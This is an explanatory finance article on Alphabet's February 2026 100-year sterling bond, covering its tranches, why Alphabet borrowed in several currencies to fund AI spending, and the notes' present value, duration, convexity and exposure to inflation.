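# Alphabet's 100-year sterling bond of February 2026

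## What did Alphabet sell in February 2026?

On 10 February 2026 Alphabet, the parent company of Google, borrowed £1 billion by selling bonds that it has promised to repay on 13 February 2126. Until then it will pay 6.125% a year to its lenders, who can sell the bonds to one another. A bond that lasts a hundred years is called a century bond. Most sellers are governments or long-lived institutions such as universities. Companies rarely sell them, and no technology company had done so since the 1990s.

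These 2126 notes (bonds due in 2126) were a small part of the almost $32 billion that Alphabet raised over two days in three currencies. Less than a week earlier, it had told investors that it might spend as much as $185 billion in 2026, largely on AI. GlobalCapital's *What Alphabet's 100 year bond tells us about the credit cycle* (2026) treats the sale as a signal of how confident lenders had become, and points out that Google was only 27 years old.

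### Bonds, yields and spreads

A bond is a loan that the borrower divides into identical pieces so that investors can trade them. Suppose a company sells a two-year bond with a face value of £100 and a coupon of 5%. The face value, or principal, is the sum the company repays at the end. The coupon is the yearly interest, as a percentage of face value. Whoever holds the bond receives fixed payments of £5 after one year and £105 after two.

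The price does change, because investors go on buying and selling the bond after the company has its money. With the price moves the yield, the single discount rate at which the promised payments are worth exactly what the bond costs. For this bond the yield *y* solves

price = 5 / (1 + *y*) + 105 / (1 + *y*)²

At a price of £100, the yield is 5%, the same as the coupon. The yield rises when the price falls. At £98, a new buyer pays less for the same £5 and £105, so the yield is about 6.1%.

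A gilt is a UK government bond. Investors think the government is very unlikely to default in its own currency, so they use gilt yields to measure what lending in sterling earns without company risk. If a two-year gilt yields 4.2% and a company's two-year bond yields 5%, the difference of 0.8 percentage points is the company's spread. Traders measure spreads in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, so they would call this spread 80 basis points.

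The price could have fallen to £98 because gilt yields rose and the company's yield rose with them, or because investors began to demand a larger spread from the company while gilt yields stayed the same. The price alone does not show which happened, and only the second would be news about the company.

### The two days

A company selling bonds hires banks, called underwriters, to gather bids. They start with a rough size and price and usually adjust both as orders come in, before fixing the final terms, often within a day. If a sale has parts with different maturities, each part is called a tranche.

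Alphabet began with a dollar bond sale on Monday 9 February. That afternoon, London time, Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Plans Tech's First 100-Year Bond Since Dot-Com Era* (2026) first reported that a sterling sale with a 100-year tranche might follow the next day. By the evening, the dollar sale had closed to bids at $20 billion, above the $15 billion the market had first expected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Embarks on Global Bond Spree to Fund Record Spending* (2026). It was Alphabet's largest dollar bond sale, exceeding the $17.5 billion raised in the previous one in November 2025.

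On Tuesday 10 February Alphabet opened two more bond sales, its first in sterling and its first in Swiss francs. Sterling investors received Alphabet's *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2026) at the start of the day. Its cover has blanks for the amounts, interest rates and dates. It lists four of the five tranches as notes "due 20" and the fifth as notes "due 21", with the last two digits of the year missing. By the end of the day Alphabet had sold £5.5 billion of sterling notes and CHF 3.055 billion of Swiss franc bonds. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026) reported that the whole fundraising took less than 24 hours.

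Alphabet agreed to borrow the $32 billion in two days but did not receive all of it that week. The dollar and sterling sales both closed on Friday 13 February, according to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For the sterling notes, that was the third London business day after pricing. Alphabet's lawyers, Cleary Gottlieb, gave a closing date of around 3 March for the franc notes in *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026).

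The three sales were also legally separate, and none depended on another going through. Alphabet registered the dollar and sterling notes with the SEC. It sold the franc notes under a separate document, through a public offer in Switzerland and private placements in some other countries outside the United States. Alphabet said it would use the money from both European sales for general corporate purposes, which might include repaying older debt.

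The dollar and franc tranches, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) and the firm's notice of the following day list them, were these:

| Currency | Year due | Amount | Coupon |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | 2029 | $2.5 billion | 3.700% |
| US dollar | 2031 | $3 billion | 4.100% |
| US dollar | 2033 | $3 billion | 4.400% |
| US dollar | 2036 | $4.25 billion | 4.800% |
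| US dollar | 2046 | $1.5 billion | 5.500% |
| US dollar | 2056 | $4 billion | 5.650% |
| US dollar | 2066 | $1.75 billion | 5.750% |
| Swiss franc | 2029 | CHF 905 million | 0.4270% |
| Swiss franc | 2032 | CHF 700 million | 0.8900% |
| Swiss franc | 2036 | CHF 575 million | 1.2525% |
| Swiss franc | 2041 | CHF 455 million | 1.5823% |
| Swiss franc | 2051 | CHF 420 million | 1.8675% |

Only in sterling did Alphabet borrow for longer than 40 years.

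### The five sterling tranches

Alphabet's SEC filing gives the amounts, maturities and coupons of the sterling notes. The last column below is the coupon multiplied by the amount, which is the interest Alphabet pays on each tranche in a full year.

| Year due | Approximate term | Amount | Coupon | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3 years | £750 million | 4.125% | £30.9 million |
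| 2032 | 6 years | £1.25 billion | 4.625% | £57.8 million |
| 2041 | 15 years | £1.25 billion | 5.500% | £68.8 million |
| 2058 | 32 years | £1.25 billion | 5.875% | £73.4 million |
| 2126 | 100 years | £1 billion | 6.125% | £61.3 million |

The coupon rises with each longer term, but by less for each added year. It increases by 1.375 percentage points from the 3-year to the 15-year notes, but by only 0.25 points from the 2058 notes to the 2126 notes, which mature 68 years later.

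Coupons are a fair guide to the yields at which the notes first sold, since companies normally set the coupon close to the yield buyers ask for and sell the bond at close to face value. RTÉ's *Alphabet sells rare 100-year bond to fund AI expansion as spending surges* gave the yield on the 2126 notes as 6.05%, probably quoted with half-yearly compounding. Gilts pay interest twice a year, and dealers often quote sterling yields on that basis, but Alphabet's sterling notes pay once a year. A yield of 6.05% compounded half-yearly is (1 + 0.0605/2)² − 1, or about 6.14% a year. This is slightly above the 6.125% coupon and corresponds to a price just under face value, whereas an annual yield of 6.05% would mean that buyers had paid more than face value. The spread at sale was 120 basis points over gilts, against 45 for the three-year notes.

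Yields in different currencies are harder to compare. On notes due in 2029, Alphabet pays 0.427% in francs, 3.7% in dollars and 4.125% in sterling. The borrower and the repayment year are the same, so the differences come mostly from the general level of interest rates in each currency, not from how much lenders trust Alphabet. Spreads remove most of this effect, which is the main reason investors use them to discuss a company's credit.

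All five sterling tranches are senior unsecured debt, which means that no particular building or business backs them and their holders rank equally with Alphabet's other ordinary lenders. The minimum holding is £100,000, which earns £6,125 a year if invested in the 2126 notes. Alphabet and its banks aimed the sale at professional investors and did not offer the notes to the general public in Britain or the European Economic Area.

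At the time of the sale, the credit rating agency Moody's rated Alphabet Aa2, its third-highest grade, and S&P rated it AA+, its second-highest. These grades are the agencies' assessments of a borrower's ability to pay its debts on time, and few companies have better ones. Both agencies had a stable outlook on the rating, meaning that neither was signalling a change in the near future. Because a rating depends mainly on the borrower, the notes due in 2029 and those due in 2126 had the same two grades, although the later repayment is much more uncertain for lenders.

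### The records

The sterling sale was by far the largest that any company had made in that currency. Bloomberg reported that the previous record was the £3 billion raised in 2016 by National Grid, the British energy network operator. According to GlobalCapital, only the UK government had ever sold as much sterling debt in one deal.

Alphabet's Swiss franc sale exceeded the CHF 3 billion that the Swiss drug company Roche raised in 2022 by CHF 55 million, or less than 2%. Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026) described the sale as apparently the largest in francs by a non-Swiss company, which is true but understates its rank, since it also passed Roche's.

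Other technology companies soon followed Alphabet into both markets without overtaking it. In May, Amazon raised CHF 2.82 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sells Swiss Franc Bond Offering in Record Six Parts* (2026). Amazon's first sterling sale, in September, raised £4.25 billion, Bahceli (2026) reported for Reuters. It had four tranches, the longest lasting 19 years.

These size records apply to the sales as a whole. Three of the other four sterling tranches were larger than the 2126 notes, which are notable for their rare maturity. According to data from both Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group, they were the first century bond from a technology company since Motorola's in 1997. Century bonds had been sold in sterling before.

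### Figures that often go wrong

Alphabet borrowed £1 billion for 100 years, about $1.4 billion at the time, not the full $31 billion or $32 billion that appears in some headlines about the bond. The 100-year bond made up a little over 4% of that total and less than a fifth of the sterling sale. The rest of the money falls due between 2029 and 2066.

Reports also give two sizes for the century tranche. TechRepublic's *Alphabet Launches Rare 100-Year Bond to Fund Massive AI Push* (2026), for instance, gives an "expected £750 million". That figure dates from the middle of the sale, when the banks were still taking bids, and the numbers rose across news reports on 10 February. The version that Gulf Times (2026) printed put the sterling sale at an expected £4.5 billion and the franc sale at a minimum of CHF 2.45 billion. A later report, Bloomberg's *Alphabet Seeks $11 Billion From Pound, Swiss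 Franc Bond Sales* (2026), put sterling at £5.5 billion, francs at a minimum of CHF 2.75 billion and the century tranche at £1 billion. TechRepublic paired the early estimate for the century tranche with the final total for the sterling sale. The figures are easier to confuse because £750 million is the correct size of a different tranche, the notes due in 2029.

Reuters put the total at $31.51 billion and Bloomberg at almost $32 billion. The small difference doesn't matter, because both added up the same three sales after converting pounds and francs into dollars. However, Bloomberg's May article on Amazon mistakenly describes Alphabet's February borrowing as dollar and euro notes. Alphabet sold no euro bonds that month. Its previous euro sale, for €6.5 billion, was in November 2025.

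## Why did Alphabet borrow for 100 years, and why in sterling?

At the end of 2025, Alphabet held $126.8 billion in cash and securities that it could sell quickly, and owed bondholders $48.5 billion, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*). It could have repaid every bond and still had $78 billion. It also had $10 billion of bank credit lines that it had never drawn on. Yet in February 2026 it borrowed almost $32 billion more in two days, some of it at over 6% a year until 2126.

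Alphabet's spending plans largely explain why it borrowed so much, but not why it borrowed in sterling, or why some of that sterling was for 100 years.

### Cash coming in and going out

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's ordinary business brings in after paying staff, suppliers, interest and tax. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which at Alphabet are mainly servers, network equipment and data centres. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, and the company can use it to buy other businesses, pay shareholders or reduce debt.

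In 2025 Alphabet had operating cash flow of $164.7 billion and capital expenditure of $91.4 billion, leaving free cash flow of $73.3 billion. It spent $45.4 billion of this on share buybacks and about $10 billion on dividends.

When Alphabet (2026) published these results on 4 February, six days before the sterling sale, it also told investors to expect capital expenditure of $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. That is about twice the 2025 figure and more than 2025's operating cash flow. If operating cash flow had stayed the same, free cash flow would have fallen to between −$10 billion and −$20 billion. Operating cash flow needed to grow by 6% to 12% just to cover the planned spending. Growth of that size was quite possible, since operating cash flow had grown by 31% in 2025, but it would have left little for anything else.

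Alphabet had other large bills coming. It had agreed to pay $32 billion in cash for Wiz, a cloud security company, and $4.8 billion for Intersect, which builds data centres and power plants. It was funding most of a $16 billion investment round in Waymo, its driverless taxi business. It had also set aside $15.6 billion for fines and legal settlements that it might have to pay within a year.

Alphabet then raised its planned spending range to $180–190 billion, and in July it raised the range again to $195–205 billion and said that 2027 spending would be higher still (S&P Global, 2026). It kept that range in its third-quarter results on 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). The table compares 2025 with the first nine months of 2026, and *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026)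 provides the 2026 figures.

| | 2025, full year | 2026, January to September |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $164.7 billion | $127.1 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $91.4 billion | $132.0 billion |
| Free cash flow | $73.3 billion | −$4.8 billion |

The deficit came late in the period. Free cash flow was −$9.1 billion in the third quarter, and Alphabet would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to reach its spending range for the year. It bought back no shares in the third quarter and sold $12.4 billion of new ones.

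Even so, Alphabet could probably have got through 2026 without borrowing, by running down its cash and stopping its share buybacks. It chose to keep a large reserve instead. Its cash and marketable securities had risen to $242.5 billion by 30 June, according to its quarterly report (Alphabet, 2026). About $80 billion of that was SpaceX shares that it could not yet sell, but the remaining $162.5 billion was still more than it had held in December.

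Holding borrowed money in reserve costs Alphabet around $100 million a year for every $10 billion, because it pays more interest than it earns. It pays an average of 4.8% on the dollar notes it sold in February, while the $4.3 billion of interest it earned in 2025 was roughly 3% to 4% of what it held. The expense is small for a company with these cash flows, if the alternative is having to sell bonds in a bad market to pay for half-built data centres. At the end of 2025 Alphabet had already committed to $149.1 billion of purchases, $113 billion of them short-term, mostly for technical infrastructure and inventory.

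### How much of the money was for AI?

According to Cleary Gottlieb, Alphabet said it would use the proceeds of both the dollar and the European notes for general corporate purposes, which might include repaying debt. This standard wording lets Alphabet spend the money on almost anything without promising its lenders anything about AI.

Debt repayment can account for very little of the borrowing. Only $2 billion of Alphabet's existing bonds fell due in 2026. Alphabet had issued another $9 billion in 2020 with coupons between 0.8% and 2.25%, so it had no reason to repay those bonds early with money borrowed at 4% or 5%. It had sold the other $38 billion or so in 2025, at average coupons of about 4.9% in dollars and 3.4% in euros, and would have gained little by replacing those bonds so soon.

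The purchase of Wiz is a more serious rival explanation, because its price was almost exactly the amount that Alphabet raised. But money is interchangeable, so the purchase explains the borrowing only if Alphabet would have needed to borrow even without expanding its capital expenditure. Suppose that operating cash flow grows by 13% in 2026, as it did in the first nine months, to about $186 billion. With capital expenditure still at $91 billion, Alphabet could pay for Wiz, Intersect and its dividends and have about $48 billion left. With capital expenditure at $180 billion, the middle of the February range, it would be about $41 billion short, which is somewhat more than it borrowed in February.

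Most of this expansion is for AI, but Alphabet does not separate AI in its totals from the computing that Search and YouTube would need anyway. S&P Global put the planned split at about 60% for servers and 40% for data centres and networking equipment, which is a breakdown by type of equipment rather than by use.

Bloomberg therefore had good reason to present the $32 billion as a sign of what AI costs. Those costs do much less to explain the 2126 notes, which raised about $1.4 billion. That would pay for around three days of capital expenditure at the rate planned in February, so Alphabet could have left the notes out of the sale without changing its data centre plans.

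### Why not borrow only in dollars?

Alphabet's bond debt grew from $11.9 billion at the end of 2024, all of it in dollars, to $101.1 billion by the end of June 2026. Fund managers and insurers usually limit how much they will lend to any one company, however safe they think it is. When a company keeps borrowing from the same investors, more of them reach their limits and the rest ask for a higher yield.

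The higher yield applies to the whole bond, not only to the last part sold. If Alphabet had raised all $31.5 billion in dollars in February, and the extra supply had pushed up the yield by 0.05 percentage points, it would have paid almost $16 million more a year in interest. It would also have used up demand that it expected to need later. Other technology companies were selling large dollar bonds to the same investors.

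Alphabet's behaviour fits this explanation well. It first sold euro bonds in 2025, and after the sterling and franc sales it borrowed in Canadian dollars and yen. It then also borrowed in Australian dollars, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026). EconoTimes reported that Alphabet had issued $45 billion of dollar notes in 2026 and the equivalent of $35.8 billion in other currencies, or 44% of the total.

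Alphabet was widening its group of lenders before it needed to. It could still borrow in dollars in February, when its dollar sale grew well beyond the expected size, and it was already preparing the European sales before it knew that result.

Paying for projects in Britain is a less convincing motive. In September 2025 Google announced that it would invest £5 billion there over two years, including a new data centre at Waltham Cross and AI research at Google DeepMind. The sterling sale totalled £5.5 billion, close to that amount. But Alphabet did not tie the notes to the pledge, and a two-year programme does not explain a 100-year loan. Early reports on the day of the sale put it at £4.5 billion, so the final size seems to have depended on investor demand. Alphabet also receives pounds from its British customers, which it could spend on these projects.

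### What the pounds cost

The day before the sterling sale, Alphabet sold 40-year dollar notes with a coupon of 5.75%. It pays that interest twice a year, which is equivalent to 5.83% paid annually. The 100-year sterling notes have an annual coupon of 6.125%, about 0.29 percentage points more than that, or £2.9 million a year on £1 billion.

This difference does not mean that sterling was the more expensive choice. Part of it compensates investors for lending for an extra 60 years. More importantly, the two figures are in different currencies, and a company that wants dollars has to count the cost of buying the pounds it owes.

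A one-year loan shows how this works. Suppose that the interest rate without company risk is 4% in dollars and 4.5% in pounds, and that £1 costs $1.36. A company borrows £100 at 5% and changes it into $136. It will owe £105 in a year, so it agrees with a bank today on the exchange rate at which it will buy those pounds. This is the forward rate. Banks set it so that nobody can make a certain profit by moving money from one currency to the other and back:

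forward rate = 1.36 × 1.04 / 1.045 = 1.3535

At that rate £105 costs $142.12, which is 4.5% more than the $136 the company received. A loan at 5% in sterling therefore costs the company 4.5% in dollars. The exchange rate cancels the half-point gap between the two countries' interest rates, but the company still pays its own spread of about half a point.

For longer loans, companies use cross-currency swaps, in which a bank supplies all the pounds for interest and repayment and receives dollars in exchange. The price includes a further adjustment, called the basis, that depends on how many borrowers want to swap in each direction. Borrowing in sterling is cheaper than borrowing in dollars only if the total cost after the swap is lower, so comparing coupons is not enough.

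Nobody can do the full calculation for the 2126 notes, because banks seldom offer swaps for more than a few decades. Alphabet could hedge the early payments and renew the contracts later, at prices that are unknown now. If it doesn't hedge, its cost in dollars depends on the exchange rate. The 2126 notes would cost the same as the 40-year dollar notes if the pound fell by about 0.3% a year against the dollar, and a rise in the pound would make the 2126 notes more expensive.

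### How Alphabet handles the currency risk

Alphabet can also reduce this risk by setting the debt against assets it already owns abroad. In its annual report, it names the pound as one of its main currency exposures and lists foreign-currency debt among its hedging tools.

Suppose a British subsidiary has net assets of £1 billion and its American parent owes £1 billion. If the pound rises from $1.30 to $1.40, the subsidiary is worth $100 million more in dollars and the debt costs $100 million more to repay, so the two changes cancel out. Accountants call this a net investment hedge. Under accounting rules, the company can record both changes directly in shareholders' equity, so the change in the debt's dollar value does not affect reported profit.

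At the end of 2025 Alphabet used $15.4 billion of its foreign-currency debt as this kind of hedge, which was nearly all of its euro bonds. By 30 June 2026 it used $23.8 billion, but this was only about half of its foreign-currency notes, which had grown to about $45.9 billion. The dollar value of the hedging debt fell over those six months, and Alphabet recorded the $804 million gain in equity.

Alphabet does not break down the $23.8 billion by currency, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes the 2126 notes. If all the older euro bonds are still used in hedges, less than a third of the notes sold in 2026 can be used that way too.

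There is little sign that Alphabet swapped the rest into dollars. The face value of its currency contracts was about $94 billion at the end of 2025 and $93 billion in June, although it had issued some $31 billion of new foreign-currency notes in between. New swaps on that scale should have raised the total, unless they replaced expiring contracts. Alphabet probably left much of the new debt in its original currencies. It can afford to do so, since interest on all five sterling tranches comes to £292 million a year, while its 2025 revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa was about $117 billion.

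### Why 100 years?

The sterling notes have an average maturity of 31 years, weighted by size, compared with about 15 years for the $20 billion of dollar notes. The difference comes from the £1 billion of 100-year notes due in 2126. Without them, the other four sterling tranches also average about 15 years.

By June 2026 Alphabet had sold bonds in six currencies, but it had borrowed for 100 years only in sterling, and for no more than 50 in the others. If it had simply wanted to borrow for 100 years, dollars would have been the natural choice, since American companies had sold century bonds before. But British pension funds and insurers have long bought very long bonds, and Alphabet seems to have chosen the maturity more to suit them than to meet a need of its own. The term is far longer than the life of its equipment, since Alphabet will have replaced its present servers many times by 2126.

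The long term benefits Alphabet by fixing its interest on this £1 billion until 2126. A company that borrows for ten years at a time has to find new lenders every decade and pay whatever rate they ask then. Alphabet may also redeem the notes early at prices set by the contract.

This protection costs Alphabet £2.5 million a year for each £1 billion borrowed, because it pays 6.125% on the 2126 notes and 5.875% on the 2058 notes. If it had borrowed for 32 years instead and invested the difference at 6%, it would have about £227 million by 2058. Spread over the remaining 68 years, again at 6%, this would cover about £13.9 million of interest a year, or 1.39% of £1 billion. The 100-year bond therefore saves Alphabet money only if the interest rate on a new 68-year loan in 2058 would have been above about 7.5% (6.125% plus 1.39%).

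Avoiding refinancing was presumably not a major aim, since Alphabet sold only £1 billion of the 2126 notes. They made up about 1.3% of its bond debt at the end of June, and it will have to repay or refinance nearly all the rest several decades sooner. Nobody knows what interest rates will be in 2058, so a company might reasonably pay for protection against having to refinance at a high rate, but these notes protect only a small part of Alphabet's debt.

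Tax explains even less about the maturity, because interest on a three-year bond is deductible in the same way as interest on a 100-year bond. American companies can generally deduct interest from their taxable profit. At the federal rate of 21%, deducting the yearly interest of £61.25 million would reduce Alphabet's tax bill by about £12.9 million, which lowers the cost of the 2126 notes from 6.125% to about 4.8%. Dividends are not deductible, which is a general reason to prefer debt to new shares, but Alphabet later sold billions of dollars of new shares anyway.

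The final suggested motive is that Alphabet wanted to show it expects to last. A promise to repay in the distant future is evidence of this when a weaker company could not afford to make the same promise. Promising to repay in 2126 instead of 2058 cost Alphabet an extra £2.5 million a year, and the executives who made the promise will be gone before repayment is due. Any company that could find willing lenders could do the same. Alphabet may well have enjoyed the publicity, but nothing in its stated use of the money suggests that it sold the notes for that reason.

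## How much of the bond's value depends on the distant future?

Investors paid £99.73 for each £100 of the 2126 notes, and only about 26 pence of that was for the £100 that Alphabet has promised to repay in 2126. The rest was for interest, and most of the price was for interest due within 30 years. Payments in the distant future have little effect on what the notes are worth, but a larger effect on how far their price moves when yields change.

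### What each payment is worth today

At a yield of 6.14%, £94.21 grows to £100 in a year, so £94.21 is the present value of £100 due in a year's time. Each further year of waiting divides the value by 1.0614 again. The 2126 notes pay £6.125 a year for 100 years and £100 at the end, so their yield *y* solves

price = 6.125 / (1 + *y*) + 6.125 / (1 + *y*)² + … + (6.125 + 100) / (1 + *y*)¹⁰⁰

If *d* stands for 1 / (1 + *y*)¹⁰⁰, the value today of £1 due in 100 years, the sum shortens to

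price = (6.125 / *y*) × (1 − *d*) + 100 × *d*

Here 6.125 / *y* is the value of receiving the coupon forever, and multiplying by (1 − *d*) removes the coupons after 2126. The notes first sold at 99.732% of face value, a yearly yield of 6.142%. At that yield *d* is 0.00258, so the hundred coupons are worth £99.47 and the principal £0.26.

| Payments up to and including | Present value | Share of the price |
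|---|---|---|
| 2038 (12 coupons) | £50.96 | 51% |
| 2056 (30 coupons) | £83.05 | 83% |
| 2066 (40 coupons) | £90.54 | 91% |
| 2076 (50 coupons) | £94.67 | 95% |
| 2100 (74 coupons) | £98.52 | 99% |
| 2126 (100 coupons and the principal) | £99.73 | 100% |

The coupon due in February 2027 is worth £5.77 today. The one due in February 2126 is worth less than 2 pence.

James Mackintosh, a columnist at the Wall Street Journal, put the principal at 0.28% of the bond's value. He probably compounded the quoted 6.05% yield once a year, which gives 0.28% instead of 0.26%. Both figures are shares of present value. Without discounting, the £100 of principal is 14% of the £712.50 Alphabet will pay on each £100 of notes.

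The principal is worth so little mainly because it is not due for 100 years, rather than because of doubts about Alphabet's survival. The yield includes extra interest for the risk that Alphabet fails to pay, but even at the lower yield of the benchmark gilt, £100 due in 2126 would be worth only about 83 pence.

The higher the yield, the smaller the principal's share of a century bond's price. In a worked exercise from the University of Washington, the principal makes up less than 0.04% of the price of a century bond with an 8% coupon and an 8% yield. If the yield on the 2126 notes fell to 3%, their price would be about £199, and the principal would account for £5.20 of it, or 2.6%. For a century bond that sells at face value with a 0.85% coupon, the share is 43%.

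If Alphabet had promised to pay £6.125 a year forever and never repay the £100 principal, the bond would still be worth £99.73 at the same yield, within a tenth of a penny of the real bond's value. The coupon is almost equal to the yield, so the endless interest after 2126 would be worth nearly as much as the principal it replaces.

### Duration

The UK Debt Management Office's *Glossary* defines a bond's duration as the average time to its payments, weighted by their present values. For the 2126 notes, the payment one year away accounts for 5.8% of the price, the payment two years away for 5.5%, and so on. Multiplying each share by its number of years and adding the results gives a Macaulay duration of 17.2 years.

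Dividing the Macaulay duration by 1 + *y* gives the modified duration, which measures how sensitive the price is to the yield. For the 2126 notes it is 17.24 / 1.0614, or 16.2. If the yield rises by a tenth of a percentage point, the price falls by about 1.6%.

Duration grows much more slowly than maturity. For bonds with the same coupon and yield as the 2126 notes, the Macaulay duration is:

| Term | Macaulay duration |
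|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.8 years |
| 20 years | 12.0 years |
| 40 years | 15.7 years |
| 100 years | 17.2 years |
| Perpetual | 17.3 years |

Extending the term from 40 years to 100 adds only a year and a half to the duration. The increase comes entirely from distant payments, which have small present values but are many years away. Payments after 2066 account for 9% of the price of the 2126 notes and 30% of their duration. Those due in the 22nd century, from February 2101 onwards, account for 1.2% of the price and 6% of the duration.

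The high coupon keeps the duration this short. Marcus Ashworth, in a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), compared the 2126 notes with an Austrian government bond that pays 0.85% a year until 2120. Over a century, the Austrian bond pays €85 in interest for each €100 borrowed, so buyers don't recover their money until the principal is repaid. Priced at face value, such a bond has a Macaulay duration of about 68 years. A one-percentage-point rise in its yield would cut the price from 100 to about 55, which is why Austria's century bonds lost so much when interest rates rose after 2021.

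Ashworth also calculated that the 2126 notes pay investors back in fewer than 17 years. Dividing the price by the coupon gives 16.3 years, but Alphabet pays interest once a year, so total interest first exceeds the purchase price with the 17th coupon, in February 2043. This payback period treats a pound received in 2043 as equal to a pound today, and an investor who has just earned back the price has not yet earned a return.

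Some estimates of the notes' sensitivity to interest rates are far too high because they leave out the coupon. The Daily Economy's *Why Do Investors Keep Buying Century Bonds?* quotes a claim that a one-point fall in long-term rates raises the price of century bonds by 40–50%, compared with 15–20% for 30-year debt. A century bond that yields around 3% would gain about 43%, but the 2126 notes would gain about 19%, and a 30-year bond on the same terms about 15%. The claim therefore compares a century bond from a time of low interest rates with a 30-year bond at rates closer to today's.

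### Convexity

Modified duration predicts that the holder will lose 16.2% if the yield rises one point and gain 16.2% if it falls one point. The holder actually does better in both cases. At a yield of 7.14% the price is £85.78, a loss of 14.0%. At 5.14% it is £119.00, a gain of 19.3%.

This difference is due to convexity. On a graph of price against yield, duration is the slope of a straight line that touches the curve at today's yield, and the curve lies above that line on both sides. The curve bends because duration changes with yield. When yields rise, distant payments lose more of their value than near ones, so duration shortens and each further rise lowers the price by less. When yields fall, distant payments make up more of the bond's value, so duration lengthens and each further fall raises the price by more.

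Convexity is the second derivative of the price with respect to the yield, divided by the price. For the 2126 notes it is about 521, against 369 for a 40-year bond on the same terms. With Δ*y* as the change in yield, the percentage change in price is roughly

−16.2 × Δ*y* + ½ × 521 × (Δ*y*)²

For a one-point rise in yield, Δ*y* is 0.01, and the two terms are −16.2% and +2.6%. Together they give an estimated loss of 13.6%, much closer to the true 14.0% than the estimate from duration alone. CFA Institute's *Yield-Based Bond Convexity and Portfolio Properties* states that the convexity adjustment matters more for large changes in yield and for long maturities. If the yield on the 2126 notes rose by three points, for example, the estimate from duration alone would be a 49% loss, but the actual loss would be 33%.

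When interest rates rise, duration causes the bond's loss and convexity reduces it. GlobalCapital had this backwards when it warned that the bond's "extreme convexity" could cause holders sharp losses if rates rose even a little. The warning about losses was still fair. A quarter-point rise would take almost 4% off the price, equal to more than seven months of interest, and by July 2026 the price had fallen well below its starting level.

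Investors may accept a slightly lower yield in return for convexity. If yields were equally likely to rise or fall by one point, the average result would be a gain of 2.7% on the 2126 notes and 1.9% on the 40-year bond. How much buyers will pay for this advantage is uncertain. When the British government considered selling gilts of more than 50 years, it asked banks and investors how such gilts would be priced. *Super-long and perpetual gilts* (HM Treasury and UK Debt Management Office, 2012) reports that their answers differed widely, partly because respondents disagreed about the value of the extra convexity.

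### Is it really a 40-year bond?

Mackintosh argued that holders can ignore the 22nd century because the notes behave like a 40-year bond. The calculations support ignoring the 22nd century better than they support the comparison with a 40-year bond. Leaving out every payment after 2100 would have lowered a February 2026 valuation of the notes by only £1.21, which is less than the effect of a 0.1 percentage point change in the yield.

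The comparison with a 40-year bond works well when yields rise, but less well when they fall. The table shows the immediate price change for three bonds with the same coupon and starting yield, assuming the borrower does not repay early.

| Change in yield | 40-year bond | 2126 notes | Perpetual bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 points | −31.8% | −32.8% | −32.8% |
| +1 point | −13.1% | −14.0% | −14.0% |
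| −1 point | +16.8% | +19.3% | +19.4% |
| −3 points | +67.8% | +91.2% | +95.5% |

In every row, a perpetual bond matches the 2126 notes more closely than the 40-year bond does. The choice hardly matters for small changes in yield, because the prices of all three bonds move by similar amounts. After a large fall in yields, though, the 2126 notes would gain far more than the 40-year bond. Respondents to the government's 2012 consultation similarly expected very long gilts to have much the same duration as existing 50-year gilts but more convexity, according to HM Treasury and the UK Debt Management Office.

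The £100 that the 40-year bond repays in February 2066 and the payments due on the 2126 notes over the following 60 years have almost the same present value today, a little over £9. But only the 40-year bond fixes what its owner will have in 2066, as long as Alphabet pays. That owner can lend the £100 again at the interest rates of the time. The owner of the 2126 notes will have a bond with 60 years left. If investors then want a yield of 10% from Alphabet, that bond will sell for about £61. If they want 3%, it will sell for about £186, unless Alphabet has redeemed it.

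Few of today's buyers will hold the notes to maturity. An investor who plans to sell in 2036 can expect ten coupons, which make up about 45% of the value. The other 55% is the present value of the 2036 sale price, which will depend on the yield investors want then for the remaining 90 years. The investor therefore needs to worry about long-term yields in 2036, but doesn't need to predict what Alphabet will be like in 2126.

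### What inflation leaves

A pound will almost certainly buy less in 2126 than it does now. The Bank of England's *Inflation calculator* converts a sum from one year to another by multiplying it by the ratio of the two years' price levels. If prices rise by 2% a year, the price level in 2126 will be 7.2 times today's (1.02¹⁰⁰), and £100 will buy what £13.80 buys now. At 3% a year, it will buy what £5.20 buys now. The table shows the same calculation for earlier dates and for the yearly coupon.

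| Year | £100 at 2% inflation | £100 at 3% inflation | £6.125 coupon at 2% | £6.125 coupon at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | £82.03 | £74.41 | £5.02 | £4.56 |
| 2056 | £55.21 | £41.20 | £3.38 | £2.52 |
| 2076 | £37.15 | £22.81 | £2.28 | £1.40 |
| 2126 | £13.80 | £5.20 | £0.85 | £0.32 |

Buyers knew that prices would rise, and part of the 6.14% yield compensates them for that. They earn about 4.1% a year after inflation if inflation is 2%, and about 3.1% if it is 3%. They lose out only if inflation is higher than they allowed for when they bought.

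Most of that loss would come well before 2126. The notes are worth £99.73 to an investor who wants a real return of 4.06% a year and expects inflation of 2%. If the investor expects 3%, they are worth about £85.30. Payments due by 2056 account for more than half of this £14.44 difference, and the principal accounts for only 16 pence. The market price of the notes falls as soon as other investors expect higher inflation and ask for a higher yield, even if that inflation has not yet arrived.

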